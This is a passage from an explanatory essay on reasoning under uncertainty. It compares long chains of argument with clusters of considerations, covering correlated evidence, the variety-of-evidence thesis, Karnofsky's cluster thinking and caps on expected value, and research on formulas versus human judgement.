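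Partial overlap is harder to judge by eye, but a simple model gives a sense of its size. Treat each consideration as a reading from an imprecise gauge. The readings follow a normal distribution around one value if the claim is true and around another if it is false, with the same spread in both cases. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two readings. Averaging n independent readings reduces the variance of the error to 1/n of its original size. When the errors are correlated, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is inversely proportional to that variance, so

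total log ratio = sum of the separate log ratios ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

If six considerations each have a ratio of 2, their logarithms add up to 4.16. With r = 0.5, dividing by 3.5 leaves 1.19, or odds of about 3.3 to 1. The table shows how quickly the combined odds from six considerations fall as r rises, and the highest odds that any number of similar considerations could reach.

| Correlation r | Equivalent number of independent considerations | Odds from six | Probability | Highest possible odds |
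|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 32 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 2 to 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand considerations would not bring the probability above 80%. The exact figures hold only for this model, in which every pair of considerations is equally correlated. Real considerations tend to come in groups, and one from a new source can add more than several from a source already counted.

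A related mistake is to count defences of a reason as further reasons. Suppose someone offers one reason with a ratio of 2 and then successfully answers five objections to it. The audience may come away with the impression of six points in favour, but they still have only one reason, worth at most about as much as if nobody had objected.

### Considerations chosen by an advocate

Even independent considerations can mislead if someone with a stake in the answer selects them. Suppose 100 independent considerations bear on a false claim. Each consideration has a one-in-three chance of favouring a claim if it is false and a two-in-three chance if it is true, so a favourable one has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/2. About 33 will favour the claim and 67 will count against it. Anyone who weighed them all would reject the claim with near certainty.

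An advocate for the claim presents eight of the 33, all accurate and relevant. The listener should stay at even odds, because an advocate could almost always find eight favourable considerations in 100, whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio of the list as a whole is therefore about 1. A listener who instead multiplies the eight individual ratios will wrongly arrive at 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

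The strength of the list as evidence depends on how many considerations the advocate had to choose from. If only eight existed and all were favourable, the odds of 256 to 1 would be correct. If the advocate had found at least eight favourable ones in a pool of ten, the odds would be about 88 to 1, and in a pool of twenty, only about 3 to 1. A listener who sees only the eight considerations cannot tell these cases apart.

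Honest people can also select evidence that favors one side. Someone who already believes a claim may notice the evidence for it first and stop looking after finding eight good reasons.

### Whether varied evidence confirms more

The danger of overlap is a reason to prefer evidence from different sources. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) that the thesis has exceptions.

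They compared two positive results from a single instrument with one positive result from each of two instruments. Nobody knows for certain whether an instrument works. With probability r it is reliable and always gives the right answer. (This r is unrelated to the correlation above.) Otherwise its answers are random, and each is positive with probability a. Two instruments confirm the hypothesis more than one only if

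(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2.

Suppose an instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable (r = 0.2), and an unreliable one gives a positive result one time in ten (a = 0.1). The left side is then 0.72, so repeating the test on one instrument should be better. If the hypothesis starts at even odds and a reliable test would settle it, two positives from different instruments raise the odds to about 12 to 1, while two from the same instrument raise them to 26 to 1. An unreliable instrument would give two positives in only one of a hundred pairs of tests, so the second positive is good evidence that the instrument works. That evidence adds less when the instruments are more likely to be reliable at the start. At r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, two instruments give 81 to 1, and one instrument used twice gives 17 to 1.

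Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that an unreliable source answers at random. Many faulty sources are biased and give the same wrong answer each time, so repeating the test with one of them adds nothing. In the first example, the single instrument now gives only 3.5 to 1, however often the scientist uses it, while two instruments still give 12 to 1. When unreliable sources are treated as biased in this way, two fully independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one does.

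Claveau also found that confirmation can fall as two sources gradually become more independent. Landes argued in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (2020) that these exceptions came from an inconsistent measure of partial independence, and showed that they disappear under a simpler one, but still did not consider the thesis vindicated. Exceptions appeared again in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), where Barbara Osimani and Landes assumed that reliable sources sometimes err and that unreliable ones lean towards positive answers.

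Evidence can also vary in what it is about. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier compared checking one consequence of a hypothesis twice with checking two different consequences. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a 50% probability and the source has a 75% chance of being reliable. Each consequence occurs a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and almost never if it is false. A positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 79%. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 79% if it is about the same consequence, but lowers it to 67% if it is about a different one.

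The drop makes sense because both consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. Similarly, a traveller who describes one remarkable coincidence may be believable, but begins to sound like someone who invents stories after describing a second. In the example, the chance that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

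Checking two consequences was worse than checking one in 28% of the model's possible combinations of values when a single source supplied both reports, and in 18% when the sources were independent. Nobody knows how often real investigations match those combinations. Evidence that differed in both source and subject always confirmed more than evidence that differed in neither. Claveau and Grenier concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Looking for varied evidence is still sensible, but how much it helps depends on how the sources are likely to go wrong.

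### What each form takes on trust

Anyone who accepts a chain trusts that its author has left out no necessary step and badly misjudged none. One bad step is enough to ruin the argument, which also affects how much work it takes a judge to check arguments in an AI debate. Readers can question every step they see, but the text doesn't show them when a step is missing, so Hanson's ten steps would read just as smoothly if he had left out a necessary eleventh.

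Anyone who accepts a cluster trusts that its considerations are independent and fairly chosen. Checking them one at a time cannot establish either point. The six newspapers all quoted the agency correctly, and the advocate's eight considerations were all sound. The reader also needs to know where each consideration came from and how many others the compiler examined and left out.

Many important arguments rely on both chains and clusters. A murder charge, for example, requires that someone was killed, that the defendant did it and that the killing was intentional. Suppose each of these three claims, given the ones before it, starts at even odds and is supported by six considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the considerations are independent, each claim reaches 98.5% and the whole charge about 95%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, each claim reaches only 77% and the whole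 charge about 45%, so the charge is more likely false than true.

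## Arguments for and against relying on a cluster

We cannot tell from arithmetic alone whether to rely on a chain or a cluster for a hard decision. Karnofsky favours the cluster. The table lists his main arguments from the GiveWell post as premises and conclusions.

| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A long chain needs every step to be present and reasonably estimated. | People often omit or misjudge a step. | One uncertain chain should not settle a decision. |
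| Successful forecasting systems combine several models and distrust outliers. | Choosing an action is enough like forecasting. | Decisions should combine several perspectives too. |
| Effects that nobody foresaw may outweigh the foreseen ones. | Outside views track unforeseen effects better than explicit models do. | Outside views deserve substantial weight. |
| People with impaired judgement should limit the influence of any argument for drastic action. | Everyone's judgement is fallible. | Everyone should limit the influence of uncertain arguments. |

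### How well the four arguments hold up

Hanson's cryonics estimate shows how much one missing condition can matter, but that is also a reason to repair the model. In a comment on the GiveWell post, Carl Shulman argued that enormous gaps between causes often arise because an analyst has explored the largest possible gains for only one of them, for example by counting effects on future generations for one charity and not the other. Karnofsky agreed that equal treatment would narrow the gaps, but replied that the analyst would then have to guess at quantities such as the long-term side effects of bednets, and that defensible guesses vary enough to change the answer. He added that cluster thinking had made him doubt claims of huge differences before he had considered such side effects. If so, it helped him avoid an error he could not yet identify, though this is only one person's account of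 his own reasoning.

The forecasting argument draws on Nate Silver, who worries when his forecasts differ radically from his competitors'. Karnofsky notes that if one component of a forecasting system disagreed with the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰, the most likely explanation would be a coding error. But forecasting systems combine predictions, while cluster thinking combines verdicts about what to do. Suppose three models put the chance that a project will save a million lives at 0.1%, 1% and 2%. The average is about 1%, so the project's expected value is roughly 10,000 lives. Averaging the probabilities does not limit how much the million-life figure affects the result. The success of combined forecasts therefore supports consulting several models, but does not by itself support a cap on large claims.

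Combining models can also hide a disagreement worth investigating. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the same discussion that when two models confidently give very different answers, the truth probably does not lie in between. One of the models is probably badly wrong, and the analyst should look for the mistake.

Karnofsky expects most of a donation's effect to come through channels the donor never considered. He suggests that expert opinion often shows which way the missing arguments would point, and that breaking common-sense moral rules often has unexpectedly bad results. He compares this to the position of an amateur stock trader, who should expect no gain from a clever idea because so many skilled people are already looking for bargains.

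Deciding which outside view to use is difficult. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky asks whether someone judging a deworming charity should start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind. Nobody had reliable figures for any of these averages. Outside views also come from familiar cases, and Karnofsky accepts that good predictions in radically unfamiliar conditions require a deeper understanding of causes. His argument is strongest where informed people have watched many similar projects succeed or fail.

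Karnofsky's example of impaired judgement is a drunk person who has found an argument for jumping from a height. Giving the argument less weight because they are drunk offers little protection, since they are still drunk when they decide how much less. A firm limit on all such arguments works better. But the person must still recognise which arguments the limit covers, even when drunk. A sequence thinker could also adopt the same limit after calculating, while sober, that it prevents more harm than it causes. Karnofsky concedes that the comparison is weaker for people with good reason to trust their own judgement, though he thinks people easily overestimate how rational they are.

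He applies similar reasoning to harmful means. The worse the immediate harm, the more robust the case for the eventual benefit should be, and promising a larger benefit does not make up for a weak case. He cites the damage people have justified with Marxist reasoning. He admits that cluster thinkers can also overestimate the robustness of an ideology, and that respect for normality can lead people to conform to terrible beliefs.

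### The formula behind the cap

The formal argument for a cap starts with the problem of ranking restaurants by their reviews. One restaurant has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Ranking them by average alone puts the first ahead. The 2011 GiveWell post describes how the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoided this result. Its formula in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant would give the first a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

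Those ten extra reviews act as a prior, meaning a belief about an option before seeing the evidence specific to it. A charity estimate comes with no review count, so the post uses the likely size of the estimate's error instead. Suppose the prior for an action's value is a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero represents an average action. Someone estimates the value at X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. The post combines the two with the same weighted average that Karnofsky later used in his 2014 supplement:

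adjusted value = (0/1² + X/s²) ÷ (1/1² + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²).

For a very rough estimate, the post sets the error s equal to X, so the correct figure could easily be 0 or 2X. The adjusted value is then X/(1 + X²), which rises to a maximum of 0.5 at X = 1 and then falls. When X is already large, doubling it also doubles the error, which cuts the estimate's weight to about a quarter and the adjusted value to about half.

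Karnofsky used this result to answer Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm a huge number of people, X, if refused. Assuming a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty does not solve the puzzle, because the expected harm is still 0.0001X, which grows with X. Under the formula, a larger threat carries less weight unless the mugger offers better evidence.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky adds that he would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, even if N were astronomically large, but would refuse to pay a stranger who merely claimed to offer the same chance. The outcome is the same in both cases and only the reliability of the probability differs, so limiting how much he values very large outcomes would not explain why he treats the two offers differently.

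Better evidence raises the cap on the adjusted value. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, which Karnofsky published later in 2011, considers several independent estimates that all equal X and are equally rough. With K estimates, the adjusted value is KX/(K + X²), which peaks at √K/2 when X = √K. Four estimates double the peak from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. Karnofsky concluded that when evidence is poor, checking a charity's story from another angle is worth more than finding a charity with a higher estimate. He warned that separate cost-effectiveness estimates usually share data and assumptions, so they are far from independent.

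### When the cap disappears

The peak depends on the error growing in proportion to the estimate. Toby Ord, a philosopher involved with the charity-recommending group Giving What We Can, questioned this assumption in a comment on the GiveWell post and suggested X/2 or √X instead. The next table compares the original assumption with an error of √X and an error fixed at 1.

| Estimate X | Adjusted value if error is X | If error is √X | If error is always 1 |
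|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 500 |

If the error is X/2, the adjusted value peaks at 1 and still falls as X grows further. With an error of √X, it approaches 1 and never falls, and with a fixed error it has no ceiling. Karnofsky defended proportional error for back-of-the-envelope estimates, arguing that the chance of the right answer being zero or less should stay the same however large the estimate is. That assumption suits the mugger's number, which has no evidence behind it. It is less suitable for measured results, since a vaccine trial that finds a large benefit is not automatically more uncertain than one that finds a small benefit.

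The normal prior is another weak point. Shulman observed that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal prior makes results that far above average so improbable that someone who held it would sooner suspect a hoax, even when shown the eradication of smallpox. He also argued that anyone who holds a normal prior must conclude, absurdly, that humanity has no long future. If humanity did have one, some cheap work against extinction, such as tracking large asteroids, would be immensely valuable, and a normal prior practically rules out charities that valuable.

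Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior was unreasonable for lives saved and suggested applying the analysis to the logarithm of the impact instead. But this can remove the cap. If value is measured in powers of ten and the prior again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate that an action is a million times as good as a typical one scores 6. If that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, its error is 1 and the adjusted score is 3, or a thousand times as good. With the same error, an estimate of a trillion times as good comes down to a million, so the action with the larger estimate still ranks higher. To restore the cap, the error must grow on the logarithmic scale too, so that a claim of a million-fold advantage could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

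In the 2014 supplement, Karnofsky replied to the complaint about the normal prior by saying that his prior describes what a better-informed model would have estimated beforehand, not how actions turn out. A hundred investments by a naive investor may include several spectacular successes even though every one was a bad bet. This is a fair answer to examples that rely on hindsight, but not to the vaccination example, because donors can know in advance that vaccines are cheap and effective.

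He also denied that the cap depends on normal distributions, since a nearly uninformative estimate should barely move any reasonable prior. He gave figures in the GiveWell discussion that supported this, from a worked example that allowed much more room for extreme values. A more optimistic but more uncertain speculative model raised the combined mean only from 5,289 to 5,310, while a more robust model raised it to 11,674. But Cotton-Barratt found an exception when two distributions are combined by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the speculative distribution is almost flat, the result has roughly the shape of the square root of the prior, which gives extreme values more probability than the prior did. With some priors, this can raise the mean without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the formal model, accepted the point.

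Even people who accept the method can disagree about how much charities differ. In a comment on the first 2011 post, reader David Barry started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that the charity was in the best 5% of its type. A typical charity of that type would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% span a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, but about $260 if they span a tenfold range.

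A cap can also prevent a justified change of mind. Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who gives a space-colonization charity top marks for potential impact while believing that nothing exists beyond the solar system. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they thought, but the charity already has top marks, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails when the most is at stake, and so may do worse on average. Beckstead similarly wanted the possibility of causing a nuclear meltdown to outweigh more certain but smaller considerations, such as rudeness or company policy.

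Karnofsky replied to Wiblin that leaving the decision unchanged could be rational. He explained to Beckstead that an argument's certainty limits its weight but does not determine it. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little, while a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high. This allows for Beckstead's meltdown if there is some real evidence for it. The thinker must still judge how much evidence moves an argument from very uncertain to moderately certain, and that judgement can determine the outcome. The case for a strict cap is strongest when the evidence does not favour one enormous number over another.

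### The case for chains

Writing out a chain of reasoning helps people find where they disagree. If two donors write down how a grant is supposed to reduce deaths, they may find that they agree about the charity's competence and disagree only about how many people will use its bednets. They can then look for evidence on that point. Karnofsky finds his outside views much harder to share, because many come from experiences he cannot fully describe. People who favour sequence thinking have often pressed him to clarify his views, and he has rarely regretted clarifying them.

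An explicit model also lets its user find out which assumptions matter. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* responds to critics who wanted the organisation to model uncertainty more explicitly. They were worried about the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. GiveWell answered that it mostly handles the problem by adjusting key inputs sceptically. It acknowledged that it had not always done so, and planned to make sensitivity checks routine, which means changing an input and recording how far the result moves. An unwritten cluster offers no comparable way to see what would happen if one consideration had half the weight.

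Chains of reasoning can also lead to unconventional conclusions. Karnofsky names three ideas he first dismissed as naive logic and later considered extremely important: the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to developing countries, potential gains from letting workers move more freely, and some people's views about which global catastrophes are most worrying. In each case, he had underestimated how thoroughly others had investigated the assumptions. These examples show that a cluster thinker can give a good argument too little weight, but they don't show how often this happens, because Karnofsky does not list the naive arguments he was right to dismiss.

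The benefit of sequence thinking he describes in most detail is depth of understanding. In his experience, people who rely on it ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects and begin with worse views, but eventually understand the subject better than people who rely on cluster thinking, who often start with reasonable views and improve less with study. He thinks cluster thinking helps people learn in a different way, because they see many uncertainties as worth resolving. Sequence thinkers tend to get stuck on one or two numbers that dominate the model and are hard to estimate, such as the value of colonizing space. The two observations are compatible if a cluster helps people decide what to investigate and a chain helps them make sense of what they find.

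Sequence thinking also corrects for scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a few people as about many. Putting every effect in the same units makes the difference in scale hard to ignore. Wiblin wanted more sequence thinking for this reason.

However, transparency does not make the inputs reliable. Karnofsky notes that when the key numbers are guesses, an analyst can often reach any conclusion they like, and may trust an intuition about an obscure quantity over a more direct intuition about the choice itself. The 2011 GiveWell post gives the example of someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. A simple comparison of estimates favours the research. Donors who followed such comparisons would also reward charities for choosing programmes with high theoretical estimates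 and withholding details that might lower them.

### Many weak arguments

A year before Karnofsky's post, Jonah Sinick defended a similar approach. Sinick, who trained as a mathematician, used to look for one relatively strong argument on each important question, and his views kept shifting as he learned more. He noticed that some other people's views held up better against new evidence, and came to believe that those people relied on many independent weak arguments.

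Sinick's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a student's expected earnings. He gave six arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more and that many well-paid jobs in finance and software require quantitative skills. Each argument faces an obvious objection. For example, able students choose these subjects and would have earned more anyway. Sinick reasoned that if each objection had a 50% chance of defeating its argument, and the objections were independent, the chance of all six arguments failing would be only about 1 in 64. Because some of the objections overlapped, he put his confidence in the claim at about 90%.

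The chance that no argument survives is one in 64, but this is not the chance that the claim is false, because a weak argument that survives makes the claim more likely without proving it. This also matters for Sinick's broader claim that about four to eight independent weak arguments can be enough for a confident judgement. Whether they are enough depends on how weak they are. Starting from even odds, four arguments with likelihood ratios of 2 bring the probability to 94%. If the ratios are only 1.2, four arguments bring it to 67% and eight to 81%.

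One critic objected that motivated reasoning is a greater danger with weak arguments, because people can easily invent them for a conclusion they like and ignore those against it. People also hear more arguments for the views of those around them. Someone surrounded by supporters of one political party will collect dozens of points in its favour, and might do better to compare the best argument from each side. The critic also warned that many arguments may come from the same source, such as a single research group or a persuasive book about diet.

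Sinick replied that he meant people should list weak arguments on both sides and judge them together, not choose a position and then collect support for it. On important questions, he said, they should also ask opponents for their arguments. He also suggested working out four to eight independent predictions that would hold if a claim were true, then checking them. This helps counter motivated reasoning because failed predictions count as well as successful ones, provided the predictions would be less likely to come true if the claim were false.

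Sinick conceded that one-sided exposure and hidden dependence were serious weaknesses, and recommended using both approaches. He gave the example of an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues are enthusiastic, the plan looks sound and impressive people are joining. A financial bubble could explain all four. He associated close scrutiny with looking for one strong argument, and thought it could reveal whether the reasons would all fail for the same cause.

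### Answering a cluster thinker

Karnofsky recognises that cluster thinking can halt a discussion. He sometimes tells people "I see no problem with your reasoning" and then gives their argument little weight. They cannot respond by defending a particular step, because he has not said that any step is wrong.

In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky advises supporters of the argument to make it more robust. They can give a stronger justification for a probability, even if both sides already accept it as the best guess, or show that a very different line of reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Karnofsky took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously when he learned that people he respected mostly agreed with it, and that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were still impressive. Both facts made a hidden mistake seem less likely, though neither repaired a particular step in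 the argument. He describes the kind of evidence critics can bring, but not how much would be enough.

Another problem is that the reason a cluster thinker gives may not be their main one. Karnofsky suspects that some people weigh many outside views they cannot list, then offer a single unconvincing reason when asked for one. Helen Toner commented that this looks very much like rationalization, where a person whose argument fails produces another. Karnofsky agreed that the two are hard to tell apart and said he often mistakes each for the other. Until he can tell which he is seeing, he gives the person's view intermediate weight, taking into account other evidence of their credibility.

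Beckstead worried that relying on a cluster could help him rationalize his own views. Someone with ten arguments can lose one and take comfort in the other nine, and few critics have the patience to refute several at once. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one is seriously weakened. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger and noted that sequence thinking has the advantage here because its transparency helps people who seek out criticism.

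In 2011 he had nevertheless defended relying on judgements he could not fully explain. He believed that his intuitive prior drew on far more information than he could name, and that a formula restricted to what he could justify might be much less accurate. He admitted that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He proposed presenting intuitions openly as intuitions and checking them through discussion, though discussion can test only the parts of a judgement that someone puts into words.

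Cluster thinkers can expose more of their judgement to criticism by writing down the considerations and their rough weights before a debate starts. Critics can then see whether the conclusion changes when a consideration fails, and whether the thinker is equally hard on speculative arguments for their own side. Critics can assess whatever remains tacit only by looking at how the person's earlier judgements turned out. That works for an investor with years of results, but helps little with a question like the value of colonizing space, where nobody has a record.

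## What studies of human judgement show

Psychologists have compared ways of combining reasons on questions such as who will do well in a job or which patient has a blood clot. The answers to these questions eventually become known, unlike the value of colonizing space. A person who uses cluster thinking has to list the considerations and then weigh them, either by a rule, such as giving each the same weight, or by feel. Studies that seem to conflict have often changed different parts of this process.

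### Weighing by rule and by feel

A linear model gives each piece of information a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that models with much cruder weights can still beat expert judgement.

One of Dawes's examples concerned 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. He took each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college, put all three on a common scale and gave them equal weight. The totals had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because Dawes had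 usable committee ratings for only 23 students. The committee had also presumably rejected the applicants it rated lowest, and the narrower range of ratings among those admitted would weaken any correlation.

The same pattern appeared in the other data sets he reviewed.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
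|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values an experimenter gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

To model each judge, researchers worked out how much weight the judge typically gave to each piece of information, then used a formula with those weights to make the same predictions. In all five data sets, the formulas were on average more accurate than the judges they were based on. Both used the same information and roughly the same weights, so the formulas probably did better because they applied the weights consistently.

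Even random weights did at least as well as the judges on average, provided each consideration counted in the right direction. The exact weights matter little because different weightings usually produce similar rankings. For two unrelated considerations X and Y, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Weights fitted to past cases can do worse than equal weights when there are few cases, and Dawes recommended at least 15 to 20 cases for each consideration.

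Robyn Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what information to consider but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

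Dawes also applied equal weights to a decision with no measurable right answer. In the 1970s, people in Denver disagreed about which bullets the police should use. Policymakers named three concerns: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. But any sensible weights would have picked one of the same eight bullets, because for every other bullet there was an alternative at least as good on all three counts.

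An equal-weight total requires each consideration to point in the same direction regardless of the others. Hitchcock's pregnancy diagnosis doesn't meet this condition, because the total would count a late period fully as evidence of pregnancy even for someone whose periods are irregular.

### How large the difference is

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. Each study compared predictions made by formula with predictions made by people. With one possible exception, the people had all the information used in the formula, and many had more. The average correlations between predictions and outcomes were as follows.

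| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation between people and the judges for about 8%. The near tie in the last row is based on only 161 judged students, including a sample of 38 in which teachers did much better than the formula. Formulas can also overfit, meaning they pick up chance patterns in old data. A stricter correction for this removed the formulas' advantage on two of the five outcomes but did not put the judges ahead.

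Kuncel and colleagues attribute the judges' lower accuracy to inconsistency and to too much attention to whatever stands out. Earlier research they cite found that judges' insights add almost nothing to accuracy on average, even though a judge who departs from their usual weights may have noticed something a formula would miss.

Research on predictions about offenders points the same way, though the evidence was poor for a long time. An overview by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the relevant studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for professional judgement. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues therefore looked only at direct comparisons in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025). Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, the total scores from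 risk assessment tools predicted reoffending better than unaided judgement did. The advantage remained after they allowed for flaws in the studies.

### A fixed list without a formula

Comparing unaided judgement with a risk assessment tool changes two things at once if the tool supplies both a list of things to check and a way of adding them up. Some tools supply only the list. With "structured professional judgement", an assessor works through a fixed set of risk factors and then decides by feel how much they matter in the case at hand.

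Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal* describes an analysis of tools for predicting violence. It found no significant difference in accuracy between tools that use a formula and tools that let the assessor do the final weighing. In child protection and health, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (2025) pooled 28 studies covering 136,700 participants and found that structured judgement did better than formulas. Most of these comparisons are between tools tested in different studies, so the tools may have differed in other ways. The results still suggest that a good part of the tools' benefit comes from making people consider the same relevant factors every time.

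Medicine is the main exception to the success of formulas. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between diagnostic rules and doctors, covering 13 conditions. In 36, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, although in 9 of those the rule spared more patients from further tests. The rule missed more cases in 8 comparisons and fewer in 2, and in those 2 it also raised more false alarms.

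In one study of 7,940 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, doctors classed 68% as low-risk, and 3.1% of those patients had a clot. A standard scoring rule classed 69% as low-risk, and 3.2% of those had a clot. In a similar study, only 1.3% of the patients another rule classed as low-risk had a clot, but the rule classed just 24% of patients that way, compared with 67% for the doctors. Sanders and colleagues think such differences mostly reflect how cautious each method is.

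In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors recorded their findings in a structured way, often including the same signs that the rule used, before weighing them by feel. This may explain why they kept up with the rules. Other possible explanations are that they could examine the patient and that emergency doctors often learn within hours whether a scan found a clot, whereas an admissions committee may wait years to learn how a student did. The review did not distinguish between these explanations. Most of the studies also had weaknesses, and the most common one would tend to favour the rules.

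### Forecasters with one big idea and forecasters with many

Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting compares people who reason in different styles, whereas the studies described so far compare a person with a formula. Karnofsky's appeal to foxes and hedgehogs rests partly on this research. Over almost 20 years, 284 experts made predictions about events such as whether a government would gain strength, lose strength or stay the same at the next election. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Long Now Foundation (2007) gives the total as 28,000 forecasts and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives it as more than 82,000, probably because the larger figure counts the rating of each outcome separately.

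Tetlock scored the experts on calibration, meaning whether events they rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and on discrimination, meaning whether they gave higher ratings to events that happened than to events that didn't. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* says the foxes used many analytical tools, drew on diverse sources and often said "however", while hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover". According to the Overcoming Bias post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, and those with extreme political views did far worse than moderate ones.

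This supports cluster thinking only in part. Tetlock did not tell anyone how to reason, so foxes may have differed from hedgehogs in other ways. Foxes were also less sure of themselves. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says his main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. Among overconfident people, anyone who hedges will tend to be better calibrated, however they combine their reasons. Rules did well here too. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) note in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

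Listing more possibilities could also make forecasts worse. In his 2005 book on the study, Tetlock reports that he asked experts to imagine several ways events might unfold before they gave their probabilities. Foxes were especially likely to find too many scenarios plausible, and gave them probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

A later forecasting tournament, funded by a US intelligence research agency, gives firmer evidence about methods. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. Open-minded people did better, as in the earlier result. So did people who were trained in probability or worked in teams. The organisers assigned training and teamwork at random, so these are more likely than open-mindedness to be causes of accuracy. The training encouraged forecasters to combine evidence in simple ways, by looking up how often similar events had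 happened and averaging several estimates.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

Sequence thinkers often estimate a quantity by breaking it into parts. To estimate how many tins of cat food a country buys each year, they might multiply the number of households by the share that keep cats and by the number of tins each of those households buys. In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found that people who answered smaller questions like these came closer to the truth than people who guessed the total directly, especially when they knew little about the subject.

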